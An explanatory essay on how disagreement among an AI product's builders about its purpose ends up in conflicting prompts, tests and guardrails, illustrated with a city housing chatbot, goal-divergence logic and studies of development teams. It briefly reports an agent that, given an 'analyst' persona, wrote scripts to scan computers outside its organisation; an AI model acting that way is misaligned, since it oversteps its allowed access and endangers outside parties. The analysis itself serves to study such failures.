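# How disagreement inside teams about a system's purpose becomes misalignment in deployment

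## What builders disagree about and how their goals conflict

Several groups usually build an AI product. Engineers choose or train a model, a product manager decides which problem it should solve, lawyers and safety staff decide what it must never do, and someone else may write the tests it must pass before release. These people can work together for months with different ideas of what they are making. If nobody settles the differences, each idea can end up in a different part of the product, and those parts then conflict when people use it.

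Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out and records what a system should do, took up this problem long before today's chatbots. *Requirements Interaction Management* (Robinson, Pawlowski and Volkov, 2003), a survey of the field, cites estimates that faulty requirements make up 25% to 70% of all software errors and that two-thirds of them are found only after delivery. The estimates date from the 1980s and 1990s and cover every kind of faulty requirement, so they show little more than that faulty requirements are common.

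A system's *intended use* is what its builders state it should do, for whom and under what conditions. EU law has a counterpart, the *intended purpose*, which authorities determine from everything the provider says about the system. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) defines a *goal* as an objective the system should achieve. A *requirement* is a condition the system must meet to be acceptable to someone with a stake in it.

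*Misalignment in deployment* means behaviour towards real users that conflicts with what the builders intended or declared. Here the term does not imply, as it often does, that the model has aims of its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of research priorities, similarly notes that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, and that much safety research therefore uses the plainer definition of alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." That definition doesn't account for builders who intended different things.

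### Use, capabilities and users

Suppose a city's housing department wants a chatbot on its website. The product lead wants it to answer every resident's question, but the city's lawyers want it to give no legal advice. Both sides have good reasons, and both would describe the project as "a chatbot that helps residents with housing."

The builders disagree about what the chatbot is for. The product lead sees it as a replacement for a telephone queue with forty-minute waits, while the lawyers see it as a guide to forms, fees and opening hours.

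They also disagree about what the model can do. The product lead has watched it correctly spot a missing date in an eviction notice, while one of the lawyers has watched it invent a deadline. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says the idea that AI can address all problems predates language models and has grown since. It adds that expecting identical outputs for the same input is often unrealistic. Two reasonable colleagues can therefore each test the model honestly and come away with opposite evidence.

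The builders also disagree about who will use the system. The product lead pictures someone with a broken boiler, while the lawyers picture a tenant with a court date next week. Views about users are easy to miss because they often take the form of what van Lamsweerde calls an assumption, a goal that someone outside the software must meet and the software cannot enforce. One such assumption is "Tenants with a legal problem will ring the advice line." If tenants type their problem into the chat window instead, the assumption fails even though the code works as written.

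In practice, people's views on the three subjects influence one another. Someone who believes the model reads notices reliably, for example, has less reason to keep anxious tenants away from it. But the subjects need different methods to resolve. The team can measure how often the model misreads a notice, and it can check the department's call records to see who asks what. Measurement can't settle whether the city ought to give tenants legal help through a website. A team that treats the whole disagreement as one about accuracy may run tests for weeks and be no closer to agreement.

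### Where each view ends up

An *artefact* is anything the team writes or builds that steers or checks the system, including manuals and public descriptions. The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions a language model receives before the user's message. An *evaluation* is a test of behaviour that the team uses to judge or approve the system. A *guardrail* is a rule, filter or mechanism for stopping unwanted behaviour while the system runs.

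In the housing department the two sides work on the same chatbot, in different files:

| Artefact | What the product lead's team writes | What the lawyers write |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Answer every question a resident asks about housing. Never send anyone away without an answer." | "Do not give legal advice." (added at the end, a month later) |
| Evaluation | 100 sample questions; an answer on the substance counts as correct | The same 100 questions; a refusal counts as correct where an answer would be legal advice, and an answer counts as correct elsewhere |
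| Guardrail | A filter that detects refusals and makes the model try again | A filter that detects legal advice and replaces it with a refusal |

The order in which the two guardrails run can determine whether the resident gets legal advice. The resident gets a refusal if the lawyers' filter runs last. If the product team's filter runs last, it catches that refusal and sends the question back to the model, which may rephrase its advice enough to pass the lawyers' filter. The engineer who chose the order probably didn't think of it as a decision about legal advice.

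The city rents its model, so the supplier also shapes how it behaves. The supplier trained the model with a *reward signal*, a score that makes some responses more likely than others, and may have published a *behaviour specification*, a written account of how its models should behave. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes the result as a "prompt stack", with the model provider's rules at the top, then the instructions of the company or agency that builds the application, then the user's. The output can reflect instructions from several parties who cannot fully see each other's constraints. For example, the supplier has never heard of the city's lawyers, who may know nothing about its reward signal.

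In ordinary software, someone often notices conflicting goals early, because a programmer who has to satisfy two people with one piece of code finds that it can't be done and asks. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue in *The Specification Paradox* that language models remove this checkpoint. Experienced developers may question contradictory requirements and seek clarification, whereas a model may turn the same requirements into something plausible. AI, they write, "transforms ambiguity into executable behavior". Their article is about generating program code and includes no experiment on this point, but the argument seems to apply to prompts too. A model that receives both lines in the table above will reply to every message, and the reply will read well.

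They also warn that when a model generates code, tests and documentation from one ambiguous requirement, a single reading can spread through all of them. Matching artefacts are therefore weak evidence that the builders agreed, because they may all reflect only one person's reading.

### Divergence and the boundary condition

On most days the chatbot can meet both of the housing team's goals, because most people ask about repairs, parking permits and the waiting list. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) gives the standard definition of this situation, which it calls *divergence*. Two or more goals diverge when they can be met together in ordinary circumstances but not in some circumstance that can arise, called the *boundary condition*.

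The formal version has three ingredients: the goals G₁ to Gₙ; a set of domain facts, Dom, which are true of the world whatever the software does; and the boundary condition B. The sign ⊨ means "logically entails". The goals diverge if some B satisfies the following:

1. Inconsistency: {Dom, B, G₁, …, Gₙ} ⊨ false. With B in force, the facts and all the goals together yield a contradiction.
2. Minimality: for every goal Gᵢ, the same set without Gᵢ does not entail false. Dropping any one goal restores consistency.
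3. Non-triviality: B is neither a plain falsehood nor merely the statement that the goals are not all met.

The definition also implicitly requires that B can occur. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016) point out in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* that this follows from minimality. If the domain facts ruled B out, the set would stay contradictory no matter how many goals one removed.

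The textbook example of conflicting goals is a pump in a mine. One goal is to switch the pump on when the water is high, since otherwise the mine may flood. The other is to keep it off when a sensor detects methane, since a running pump may cause an explosion. A controller can meet both goals for years, but it can't meet both when the water is high and there is methane in the air.

The chatbot fits the same mould. Write *q* for "a resident asks a housing question", *l* for "the answer would be legal advice", *a* for "the chatbot answers on the substance" and *v* for "a resident asks whether an eviction notice is valid". The notation comes from temporal logic, where □ means "always", ○ means "at the next step" and ◇ means "at some point":

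- G₁ (product lead): □(q → ○a)
- G₂ (lawyers): □(l → ○¬a)
- Dom: □(v → (q ∧ l)), that is, asking whether a notice is valid is a housing question, and answering it is legal advice
- B: ◇v

Once a tenant asks about a notice, G₁ requires the chatbot to answer at the next step and G₂ forbids it to. Dropping either goal removes the contradiction, since the chatbot can refuse without G₁ and answer without G₂. Tenants do ask about notices, so B can occur.

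The contradiction depends on Dom, because only Dom connects explaining an eviction notice with giving legal advice. The product lead may well dispute Dom and argue that explaining a notice is giving information, not legal advice. The two sides could then sincerely agree to both goals and still be building different chatbots.

Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo (2001), in *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*, show that a careful reviewer can miss this because every pair of documents in a set can be consistent even when the whole set is not. Suppose that G₁ is in the prompt, G₂ is in a legal policy, and Dom is in the city's glossary, which defines legal advice. Any two of these documents are compatible, so only someone who considers all three together, with an eviction notice in mind, will see the problem.

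It also matters how broadly a team states B, because *v* is only one instance of the conflict. Tenants also ask whether a landlord may keep a deposit or raise the rent in the middle of a lease, and these questions set the same two goals against each other. A team that fixes only the eviction case will still face the conflict when a tenant asks about a deposit. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) makes the point that engineers learn more from the most general boundary conditions, because narrower ones capture only part of the situation. For the chatbot, that would be ◇(q ∧ l), which means that at some point a resident asks any housing question whose answer is legal advice.

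Robinson and colleagues suggest finding the boundary condition B without formal logic, by taking two requirements and asking what condition could make them conflict, and then how likely that condition is. They give the example of an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in high winds. To stop pilots from braking in the air, the software allowed braking only once it detected the plane's full weight on the wheels. It did not detect the full weight on that runway, and the spoilers, brakes and reverse thrust stayed off for up to nine seconds. The plane ran off the end of the runway, and people died. The two requirements, no braking in flight and braking on landing, are both obviously right, and the rain was the boundary condition that brought them into conflict.

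### Two tests that both pass

Testing may hide the housing team's disagreement. Of the 100 questions in the evaluation, 10 ask, in various words, whether an eviction notice is valid. The product test counts an answer as correct on all 100. The legal test counts a refusal as correct on those 10 and an answer as correct on the other 90. Each side has set its pass mark at 95%, so a system that refuses five of the 10 eviction questions and answers everything else passes both tests.

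Suppose the chatbot answers all 90 ordinary questions and *k* of the 10 difficult ones. Its product score is 90 + *k* and its legal score is 100 − *k*. It passes the product test only if *k* is at least 5, and the legal test only if *k* is at most 5.

| Eviction questions answered | Product test | Legal test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 90% | Fails the legal test |
| 5 of 10 | 95% | 95% | Passes both |
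| 0 of 10 | 90% | 100% | Fails the product test |

So the product lead's policy and the lawyers' policy both fail. The only chatbot that passes both tests answers half the tenants and turns the other half away, which nobody on the team proposed. An engineer who adjusts the prompt until both tests pass will arrive at this compromise without realizing it is one. Neither test specifies which five of the ten questions get an answer, and there are 252 ways to choose them. The model's choice may depend on whether a tenant writes "Is this notice valid?" or "Can he really throw me out in ten days?", so two neighbours with the same letter from the same landlord could get different treatment.

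If *m* of the 100 test questions are boundary questions, the chatbot passes both tests when *k* is between *m* − 5 and 5.

- If *m* is 5 or less, every behaviour passes, including both sides' preferred policies, and the tests cannot detect the disagreement at all.
- From 6 to 10, only a mixture passes.
- From 11 upwards nothing passes, and the team is forced to talk.

A test set with more hard questions would have helped the housing department. So would reporting the 10 hard questions separately, because the chatbot scores 50% on them by either side's marking, which nobody could mistake for success. The share of hard questions among real users also need not match the share in the test, and it could be far higher in a month when a large landlord evicts all the tenants in a building.

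### Ways of resolving a divergence

The most direct way to resolve the conflict is to *weaken a goal* so that it no longer applies when B holds. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) works through both options for the mine. The pump can run when the water is high and there is no methane, or it can stop for methane only when the water is not high. Both versions are logically consistent, but the first risks a flood and the second an explosion. For the chatbot, the choices are "answer every question except those that call for legal advice" and "give no legal advice except on whether an eviction notice is valid". The formal work makes the choice explicit, but somebody still has to decide which harm the city would rather risk.

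A team can also *rank the goals*, leaving both as written but stating which takes priority when they conflict. Van Lamsweerde notes that priorities are often used this way. A ranking covers even boundary conditions nobody has thought of yet. But for a language model, the ranking is one more instruction, which the model may not follow. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found some studies in which stated priorities helped models settle conflicts between values. They also found evidence that stating values in plain language doesn't guarantee that a model will act on them or resolve conflicts as intended. The housing team should probably rank its goals and then test the ranking on eviction questions.

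The team can try to *prevent B*. A menu in front of the chat window could include the question "Have you received a notice from your landlord?" and direct those who click yes to the advice line. This will cut the number of eviction questions, but some people will skip the menu, so the team still needs to decide how to handle the rest.

Or it can *hand B to a person*. The chatbot recognises the question, gives no opinion and passes it to a housing officer who replies the same day. This resembles what van Lamsweerde calls agent substitution, one of the remedies listed for obstacles (circumstances that block a single goal). It is the option most likely to please both sides, provided that the product lead's goal was "every resident gets an answer" and not "every resident gets an answer from the chatbot". Which of the two it was is worth discussing. But this option adds the assumption that an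 officer will be available. If the department leaves the post vacant, the handover is in effect a refusal.

Van Lamsweerde reports a three-step negotiation procedure for resolving such conflicts. The team identifies everyone with a stake and what each wants, records the conflicts and their risks, and bargains towards a set of goals that all accept, repeating these steps as the project goes on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls human disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", though it points to voting and similar procedures that people accept even when they lose. It is concerned with whole populations of users, whereas a housing department can settle disagreements more easily because its head can decide.

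### Where the formal method gives out

All this requires goals that someone has written down precisely. Carvalho and colleagues built a tool that proposes resolutions automatically, but it needs the goals, and the conflicts already found among them, in temporal logic. They tried it on 25 specifications from the research literature. It found resolutions for all of them, but its best search methods produced something similar to human experts' repairs in only 3 of the 8 cases where such repairs were available. The tool also depends on the existing specification being close to what the engineers want, which can't be assumed when a team disagrees about the product's purpose.

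Degiovanni and colleagues describe goals as typically too ideal at the start, partial and imprecise. According to Robinson and colleagues, many projects keep their requirements informal and only estimate how they interact. Van Lamsweerde reserves formalisation for the critical parts of a system because it takes effort and excludes people who don't read logic, a group that generally includes lawyers and product leads.

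Some goals also can't be treated this way, even in principle. Requirements engineers call a goal *soft* when there is no clear-cut test for whether a system has met it. "Be helpful" is a soft goal. A reply that politely sends a tenant to the advice line is somewhat helpful, and so is one that explains the notice, so a strict contradiction never appears. Neumann and colleagues observe that the instruction contains judgements about what it means and whose perspective counts. Two people can endorse it for a year while disagreeing about what it requires.

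Vagueness lasts because it is socially useful. In case studies of NASA projects, Nuseibeh and colleagues found that developers often disputed whether a reported inconsistency was one at all. The developers objected that the analysts had assumed something or had the wrong model, or said they had already fixed the problem. Some of this was saving face, and some was possible only because the descriptions were loose enough to allow either reading. Similarly, if the lawyers had written only "be careful with legal topics", the product lead could maintain that the chatbot is careful.

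For most AI teams, the 1998 definition is probably more useful as a list of questions than as a calculation. A team can ask what each side wants, which fact makes the two goals conflict, and whether everyone accepts that fact. It can also ask in what circumstance the conflict occurs, how often that circumstance will arise, and whether giving up either goal would end the conflict.

### Unnoticed, left open, or decided on paper

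Whether a team noticed a disagreement before it reached users affects what the team could have done about it. Nuseibeh and colleagues consider unnoticed disagreements the worst, because nobody can weigh a risk they don't know about. In the housing department, the disagreement goes unnoticed while both tests pass and each side believes it has won.

A team may also see the disagreement and leave it open, which is often sensible. Nuseibeh and colleagues list several responses short of resolving an inconsistency: ignoring it because the risk is small, deferring it until the team knows more, circumventing it by changing the rule it breaks, or improving the description without removing every fault. It can also be right never to fix an inconsistency. In one 300-page NASA specification, a flowchart no longer matched the text it was supposed to illustrate. The developers left the flowchart as it was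 and added a note that the text took precedence.

Leaving an issue unresolved becomes dangerous when circumstances change and nobody reconsiders it. The Ariane 4 rocket's software violated a safety requirement that it handle all exceptions, meaning errors that arise while a program runs. The developers had switched off the handling for some exceptions to save memory and time, after analysing the risk and correctly concluding that a particular number would never grow too large. Ariane 5 reused much of the software on a different trajectory, but nobody repeated the analysis. The number grew too large, and the flight ended in disaster. A boundary condition that could not occur in the old domain could occur in the new one. The housing chatbot would be in the same position if the city tried it out on parking permits, postponed the question of legal advice as irrelevant, and then extended the service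 to tenants without revisiting that question.

A disagreement can also keep affecting the system after someone has decided it, if the losing side's artefact stays in place. Suppose the head of the department rules for the lawyers in March and an engineer rewrites the prompt, but the product team's test is still in the release process and now fails at 90%. In June a new engineer sees the failure, softens the prompt until the chatbot answers five of the ten eviction questions again, and ships it. Everyone who attended the March meeting would truthfully say that the matter was closed. The NASA developers could safely leave their outdated flowchart in place because the people reading it could also read the note, but a test or a filter keeps running until somebody removes it.

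These states look alike from outside. A tenant who receives legal advice from the chatbot in July cannot tell whether the team never saw the problem, was still discussing it, or had settled it in March. Telling them apart requires internal evidence, such as meeting notes, messages, the change history of the prompt, or testimony.

### Four questions and three rival explanations

Since many failures have nothing to do with disagreement, a claim that one did needs a test. Four questions provide it.

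1. *Did the builders differ?* This calls for evidence about people. Contradictory documents are not enough, because, as Robinson and colleagues explain, documents also become inconsistent for technical reasons: they are long, they change, several analysts use the same word differently. None of that requires two people who want different things.
2. *Did the difference enter separate artefacts?* Teams argue all the time, and often one side wins and the product reflects its view throughout. The argument is then part of the history but not part of the machine.
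3. *Did those artefacts conflict?* A cautious manual and an enthusiastic prompt may differ in tone and never collide. There has to be a boundary condition.
4. *Did that conflict cause the failure?* One has to ask what would have happened if the artefacts had agreed.

The fourth is the hardest. Suppose the chatbot tells a tenant that a valid notice is invalid, and the tenant stays put and loses the flat. The conflict between the lawyers and the product lead was a cause, because the chatbot would have refused to answer under the lawyers' policy alone. The chatbot's misreading of the notice was also a cause, and it might have made the same mistake if it had answered under the product lead's policy alone. Leaving out either cause would be misleading.

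Misalignment in deployment has three possible explanations other than disagreement over the four questions. The simplest is *plain error*, which better agreement would not have prevented. For example, everyone at the department wants eviction questions refused, but the engineer who builds the filter leaves out the Spanish word for eviction.

A *technical limit* is harder to rule out when the system is a language model. Even if the whole team wants refusals and the prompt clearly requires them, the model may still give advice one time in thirty. Neumann and colleagues found that written instructions have uneven effects, so a prompt's failure is poor evidence that the team disagreed. A useful check is to remove the suspected conflict and run the same questions again. If the chatbot still advises tenants with only the lawyers' instructions in place, the conflict is not the main cause.

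Misalignment can also come from *deliberate choice*. The head of the department may know that the chatbot will sometimes give legal advice, judge that more tenants will gain than lose, and release it while the department still promises on its website that the chatbot gives none. This is misalignment in deployment because the behaviour conflicts with what the builders declared. Nobody was confused about the purpose. Someone with authority chose one and published another, so a better requirements process would not have prevented it.

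*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which proposes a requirements method for machine-learning systems, recommends treating failures as evidence about requirements and domain assumptions, as well as defects to repair. This is good advice, but it can tempt people to read too much into past disagreement. Somebody in any large team will have had doubts, and after a failure those doubts are easy to find and look like a warning that others ignored. A "yes" to the first question therefore means little until the other three are also answered.

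## What studies of development teams have found

Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe interviewed staff on 17 large software projects for *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (1988). They concentrated on three problems that hurt productivity and quality: few people understood the field the software would be used in, requirements kept changing and conflicting, and communication broke down.

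*Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a C2 Wiki page where programmers discuss the study, quotes some of the findings and describes the systems as mostly military. Designers needed scenarios of how people would use the system, but customers seldom passed these on. On about a third of the projects, a single engineer had remarkable control over the direction and the outcome. These engineers stood out because they knew more about the field than their colleagues.

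Conflicts are also harder to see when a team knows little about the field. The housing department's two goals conflict only because explaining an eviction notice counts as legal advice. If only one person on the team knows that, the team will notice the conflict only if that person reads both the prompt and the policy.

### Separate teams, separate parts

Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations that were building products around machine-learning models. They studied where data scientists and software engineers have to work together and what goes wrong there. Three tasks were especially hard: working out the requirements and dividing them among components, negotiating the quality and quantity of training data, and fitting the model into the rest of the software.

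Two of the organisations divided the work differently. In one, eight people were building a health product for a government client. They trained the model first and planned the product around it. Their only data scientist felt somewhat isolated, and the team heard from users only when things went wrong. In the other, a small team wanted a quality-control tool for its own production process and hired four data scientists from another company to build the model. The product team set the model's requirements and supplied the data, and relations between the two companies were distant and formal. Data scientists in that position know the product's purpose mainly from the customer's description.

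Nahar and colleagues also draw on earlier research showing that organisations tend to assign teams to components, so where teams must coordinate depends on the software's structure. This suggests how a disagreement between teams could end up in the software itself. If the lawyers own the filter and the engineers own the prompt, each group can build its own view of the product into its part without asking the other.

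The interviews are weaker evidence about who disagreed with whom. The researchers spoke to 23 people who worked mainly on machine learning, but only five managers and no clients. At several organisations they could interview only one person. A data scientist's complaint about a product manager is poor evidence of what the manager wanted. The teams' documents may not fill this gap either. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), a later study in the semiconductor industry, reports that Nahar and colleagues also found that ordinary software documents often fail to capture how a model behaves or what data it depends on.

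Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, studied how a corporate data science team decides what problem it is solving. One of the two researchers worked for six months as a data scientist at an American e-commerce and media company, on its core team of eight to eleven people, and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

Teams have difficulty settling on the problem to solve because a business aim rarely specifies what a model should predict. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, give the example of a "successful employee", a term whose meaning people dispute when they try to measure it. One manager may mean someone who stays for five years, while another may mean someone who sells a lot in the first year. Each definition produces a different model, and a team could truthfully describe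 either model as a tool for finding successful employees.

*Trust in Data Science* (2020), by Passi and Steven Jackson, describes the continual work of translating technical decisions for colleagues without technical training. It also draws on six months of fieldwork with a team of eight to eleven at an American e-commerce and media company. The company has a different pseudonym in each paper, but the descriptions match so closely that the two papers probably come from the same fieldwork. They should therefore count as evidence from one company.

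### Two measures of success for one health app

A small study of a health app comes closest to showing two builders with different goals for the same model. The app reminds people with type 2 diabetes to get up when they have been sitting too long. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, separately asked the app's project manager, data scientist and software engineer what the system needed to do.

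The app can err by telling someone who is already standing to stand up, or by failing to remind someone who has been sitting for hours. The project manager considered unnecessary reminders worse because they irritate people, who may then stop using the app, whereas people don't notice a missing reminder. Avoiding unnecessary reminders requires high *precision*, the share of reminders that are correct. But the data scientist had built the model for high *accuracy*, the share of all its judgements that are correct.

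The two measures can favour different models. Suppose a team tries two versions on 1,000 occasions, and on 900 of them the user really has been sitting too long:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting too long, gets a reminder | 890 | 800 |
| Sitting too long, gets none | 10 | 100 |
| Already moving, gets a reminder anyway | 40 | 5 |
| Already moving, gets none | 60 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 89.5% |
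| Precision | 95.7% | 99.4% |

A data scientist who maximises accuracy will choose version A, which sends eight times as many mistaken reminders. The project manager would choose version B and accept the 100 missed reminders, yet both could tell a meeting that the model "performs well".

Although the app was in a late stage of development, the team had not discussed which mistake was worse before the researchers asked, so the project manager may have formed the preference during the study. The data scientist could not attend the final interview, so there is less evidence about the data scientist's view. Ahmad and colleagues also did not measure how many mistaken reminders users received, or whether anyone stopped using the app because of them. On the four questions, the case offers fair evidence that the builders differed and that one view had gone into the model, but no evidence that the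 difference caused a failure.

The same project also had a fault that could have occurred even if everyone on the team had agreed about the app's purpose. The team had trained the model on 27 sensor readings a second, but the device sent only two, so the predictions were wrong until somebody changed the device.

The study has other limits. It covers three people on one project, the researchers were trying out their own method for collecting requirements, and one of them had helped write an earlier paper about the app. Still, asking each person separately revealed a difference that had not come up while they worked together. The project manager also learned only from the researchers' diagram that the data scientist had changed how much sensor data the model used.

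### How teams that build agents work out what they want

*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer account of current practice. It draws on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 36 people who build *agents*, software in which a language model uses tools to act on a user's behalf. Twenty-six were developers and five were product owners or managers. More than half of the 36 worked for companies that build for outside clients, and 15 belonged to teams of three people or fewer.

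The researchers used a form of *grounded theory*, building their explanation from the interviews instead of testing an existing one. They labelled the transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into categories, and looked for more participants who could fill the gaps. The last 11 interviews added nothing new to the categories. They then showed the result to six of the participants, who recognised their own work in it.

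According to the theory, teams discover an agent's requirements in a cycle of four phases rather than fixing them at the start. A tension between two demands moves the team from each phase to the next.

| Phase | What the team does | Tension | How teams resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Starts from a vague need and decides which parts call for an agent | Requirement against implementation: the prompt looks like engineering but fixes what the agent must do | Treat the prompt as a decision about requirements, taken within a technical discussion |
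| Building | Writes the prompt and chooses the model and tools | Control against unpredictability: tight limits make an agent safer but less useful | Accept some unpredictability and set limits according to the risk |
| Evaluating | Runs the agent repeatedly on test questions and unusual cases | Client against technical team: the people who build the agent don't approve it | Give the client the last word |
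| Discovering | Studies failures and whatever the client rejected | Fixed specification against requirements learned from failure | Rewrite the requirements as evaluation criteria for the next round |

Of the four tensions, only the one between client and technical team is plainly a difference between groups of people. A developer working alone would still have to trade control against usefulness, for example. But each tension can lead colleagues to disagree. Two people may well want different limits on an agent because they have different users in mind.

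The interviews also suggest why such differences can go unspoken. One participant, P1, said there is always one requirement "both stated and unstated, that the model must work well," which everyone can agree to. Another, P3, said the developers communicated with the manager only through an intermediary. P3 also described building test sets, often generated by a language model. If nobody compares such a test set with what the client wants, the team will approve the agent based on the language model's version of the task.

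Some teams don't follow this cycle. P17 worked on a small, well-defined project where the first written requirements were close to right and stayed that way. The researchers also expect the theory to fit less well in heavily regulated fields and very large organisations, where people specify more in advance. Some participants said compliance rules can block or change a requirement before anyone evaluates the agent.

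### Who should review the prompt

Participants in a study by Cannavale and colleagues disagreed about how to classify a system prompt. P14 considered it "a requirements decision", while P12 considered it "a technical/implementation tweak". The researchers don't report that the two worked together, so this difference between practitioners is not a documented dispute inside a team.

In ordinary software, someone writes "the system must refuse legal questions" in a requirements document, and a programmer writes code that refuses them. In a prompt, the same sentence both states the requirement and steers the model, so editing it changes both the requirement and the system's behavior.

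Whether a team treats a prompt as implementation or as a requirement tends to determine who reads it before release. If the housing department treats its prompt as implementation, another engineer will check that the tests pass and the replies are short enough, but nobody will think to show it to the lawyers. If the department treats the prompt as a requirement, the lawyers and the product lead both have to approve it, and they may discover that they want different things.

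P4 thought the prompt was a technical matter if the developers chose to use AI, but belonged in the discussion of requirements if the client asked for AI. This rule depends on who had the idea, which may have little to do with who bears the risk. A city could leave the choice of technology entirely to its engineers and still need its lawyers to read a line in the prompt about eviction notices.

When the researchers returned to participants with the theory, they heard that the prompt often replaces a separate specification. The team then has nothing to compare the prompt with to notice that a rule has disappeared. An engineer who deletes a line to improve the chatbot's tone may also delete the only record of a requirement.

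Cannavale and colleagues recommend that teams keep every version of a prompt, review prompts with the people who have a stake in the system, and record which decision each part implements. But reviewing every edit in full would be slow. P3 estimated that 80% of the work is prompting, and lawyers can't approve wording that changes several times a day. A team could instead rerun its boundary questions after each edit and ask the lawyers to review the prompt only when the answers change. This would also catch edits that look harmless but change the chatbot's behaviour.

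The study relied on interviews and did not examine any prompts, so it can't show how often real prompts contain conflicting instructions. Measuring that would require an audit of the prompts.

### Requirements that appear only after a failure

Participant P19 described an agent meant to analyse logs of computer activity. Its prompt gave it the persona of an "analyst". The agent interpreted this too literally and began writing scripts to scan computers outside the organisation, so P19 proposed a drastic rewrite of the prompt.

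Probably nobody had written "do not scan other people's computers", because nobody expected an agent that read logs to try. The word "analyst" seemed to describe a tone or a level of skill. Once the agent acted on a broader meaning of the word, people could see and write down a limit they had always taken for granted. In another case, P11's team reviewed an agent's failures and added a requirement that it avoid unfounded confidence. The product manager delayed the release.

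A missing requirement may be an oversight rather than a sign of disagreement. If everyone in P19's organisation would have forbidden the scans, comparing the team members' views beforehand would have found no difference. A failure reveals a disagreement only when people judge the same behaviour differently. For example, the housing department's product lead could think a confident answer about an eviction notice helped the resident, while the lawyers could consider it a breach.

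Whoever decides what counts as a failure therefore also decides which requirement the team adds. In this study, that was usually the client or management. This may be sensible, but it can hide the engineers' objections, because the new requirement enters the test set without any sign that someone argued against it.

Requirements that teams discover this way also complicate later investigations. After an incident, a team may sincerely say that it never wanted the behaviour, even though nobody had considered it before. Evidence that builders disagreed about a system's purpose is much stronger if it dates from before the failure.

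### An aid to planning across roles

Researchers have tried to reveal such differences while a product is still being planned. For *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight practitioners, one of whom said, "My PM often overestimates what the model can achieve." They then built a web tool in which a developer describes a planned system in blocks, one for each stage of development, such as defining the task, collecting the data and testing.

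A product manager or designer goes through the blocks with a checklist. Its questions about testing cover what success would mean and whether the chosen measures are sufficient, which the health app's team had not discussed. The full version can also produce *personas*, which are invented stakeholders, and use a language model to simulate their reactions to the plan. The lite version has the checklist but no personas.

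The researchers tested the tool with 18 practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. Each developer drafted three plans for systems adapted from real AI incidents. The product manager and the designer then worked alone to look for harmful design choices, using a different tool for each plan. The comparison tool was a Google Docs file with an existing framework for identifying harms.

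| Tool | Average number of problems found | Median likelihood rating (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with the harm framework | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO, lite version | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO, full version | 5.6 | 3.25 |

The differences in the number of problems found were all statistically significant. The checklist and the personas each seem to have raised that number by nearly two per plan. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which tool each problem came from, rated those from both versions of AI LEGO as more likely to occur than those from Google Docs. They found no significant difference in severity.

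This is good evidence that a structured plan helps outsiders criticise a design, at least in a short exercise. It is weaker evidence that a plan helps teams settle disagreements, because a team could find every problem and still disagree about which ones to fix. The teammates were strangers, each took part in a separate video call, and the developers never had to respond to the criticism. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that developers in real companies may not readily act on such feedback.

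### The missing link to failures in use

Nobody in the AI LEGO study built the planned systems, so the researchers could not tell whether finding more problems would have prevented harm. The field studies document differences between builders, poor communication and late requirements, but none measures whether teams that disagree more release products that fail more.

Their samples could not have supported such a measurement. Cannavale and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, referrals and a public LinkedIn post, and Nahar and colleagues used personal networks, events and recommendations. People who agree to talk about collaboration may have had unusually bad or unusually good experiences of it. Most of the evidence is also self-reported, and a participant can sincerely connect an argument to a later failure without knowing whether the product would have failed anyway.

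A stronger study would follow many teams, starting before release. Researchers would ask each builder separately what the system should do in, say, 20 difficult situations, and score how much the answers differ. After release, they would track complaints and incidents and check whether the failures occurred in the situations that had divided the team. This check matters because a difficult project may produce more arguments and more failures without one causing the other.

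### Reasons to keep a disagreement open

Nuseibeh and colleagues argue that developers should sometimes tolerate, and even encourage, inconsistency between their descriptions of a system instead of removing every difference as early as possible. This lets people work in parallel, stops a team from committing too soon, and keeps every stakeholder's view under consideration. A team can also use an inconsistency to find where its shared understanding has broken down.

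For example, they studied a NASA space probe with a main processor and a backup. Both were supposed to repeat the last part of a critical operation if a fault occurred within three seconds of its end, but the backup would already have suspended itself by then. The engineers could avoid the problem by adding a delay to the end of each operation, but they had not designed any of the operations yet. The researchers recommended leaving the inconsistency alone until the operations were designed, and recorded that someone had to look at it again.

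Deciding early would have meant solving a problem that might never arise. Early checking can waste effort too. On another NASA project, the researchers checked a specification for consistency while its authors were revising it, and the specification changed so much that the checks no longer applied.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue for keeping disagreement because people learn from it. Someone who expects a colleague to object has a reason to bring evidence. Each side also looks harder for support for its own view and for faults in the other's, so the group gathers more information than it would if everyone agreed. Even when nobody changes their mind, an informed colleague's disagreement is a reason to be less confident.

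Some researchers warn that common procedures discard useful information from dissenting team members. If five people test a model and only one spots a privacy risk, because she knows about another dataset, a majority vote will discard the most useful answer. The researchers suggest asking people for their reasons as well as their verdicts, so that others can tell expertise from error. They accept that disagreement takes time and causes friction, and that not every minority view deserves to be included.

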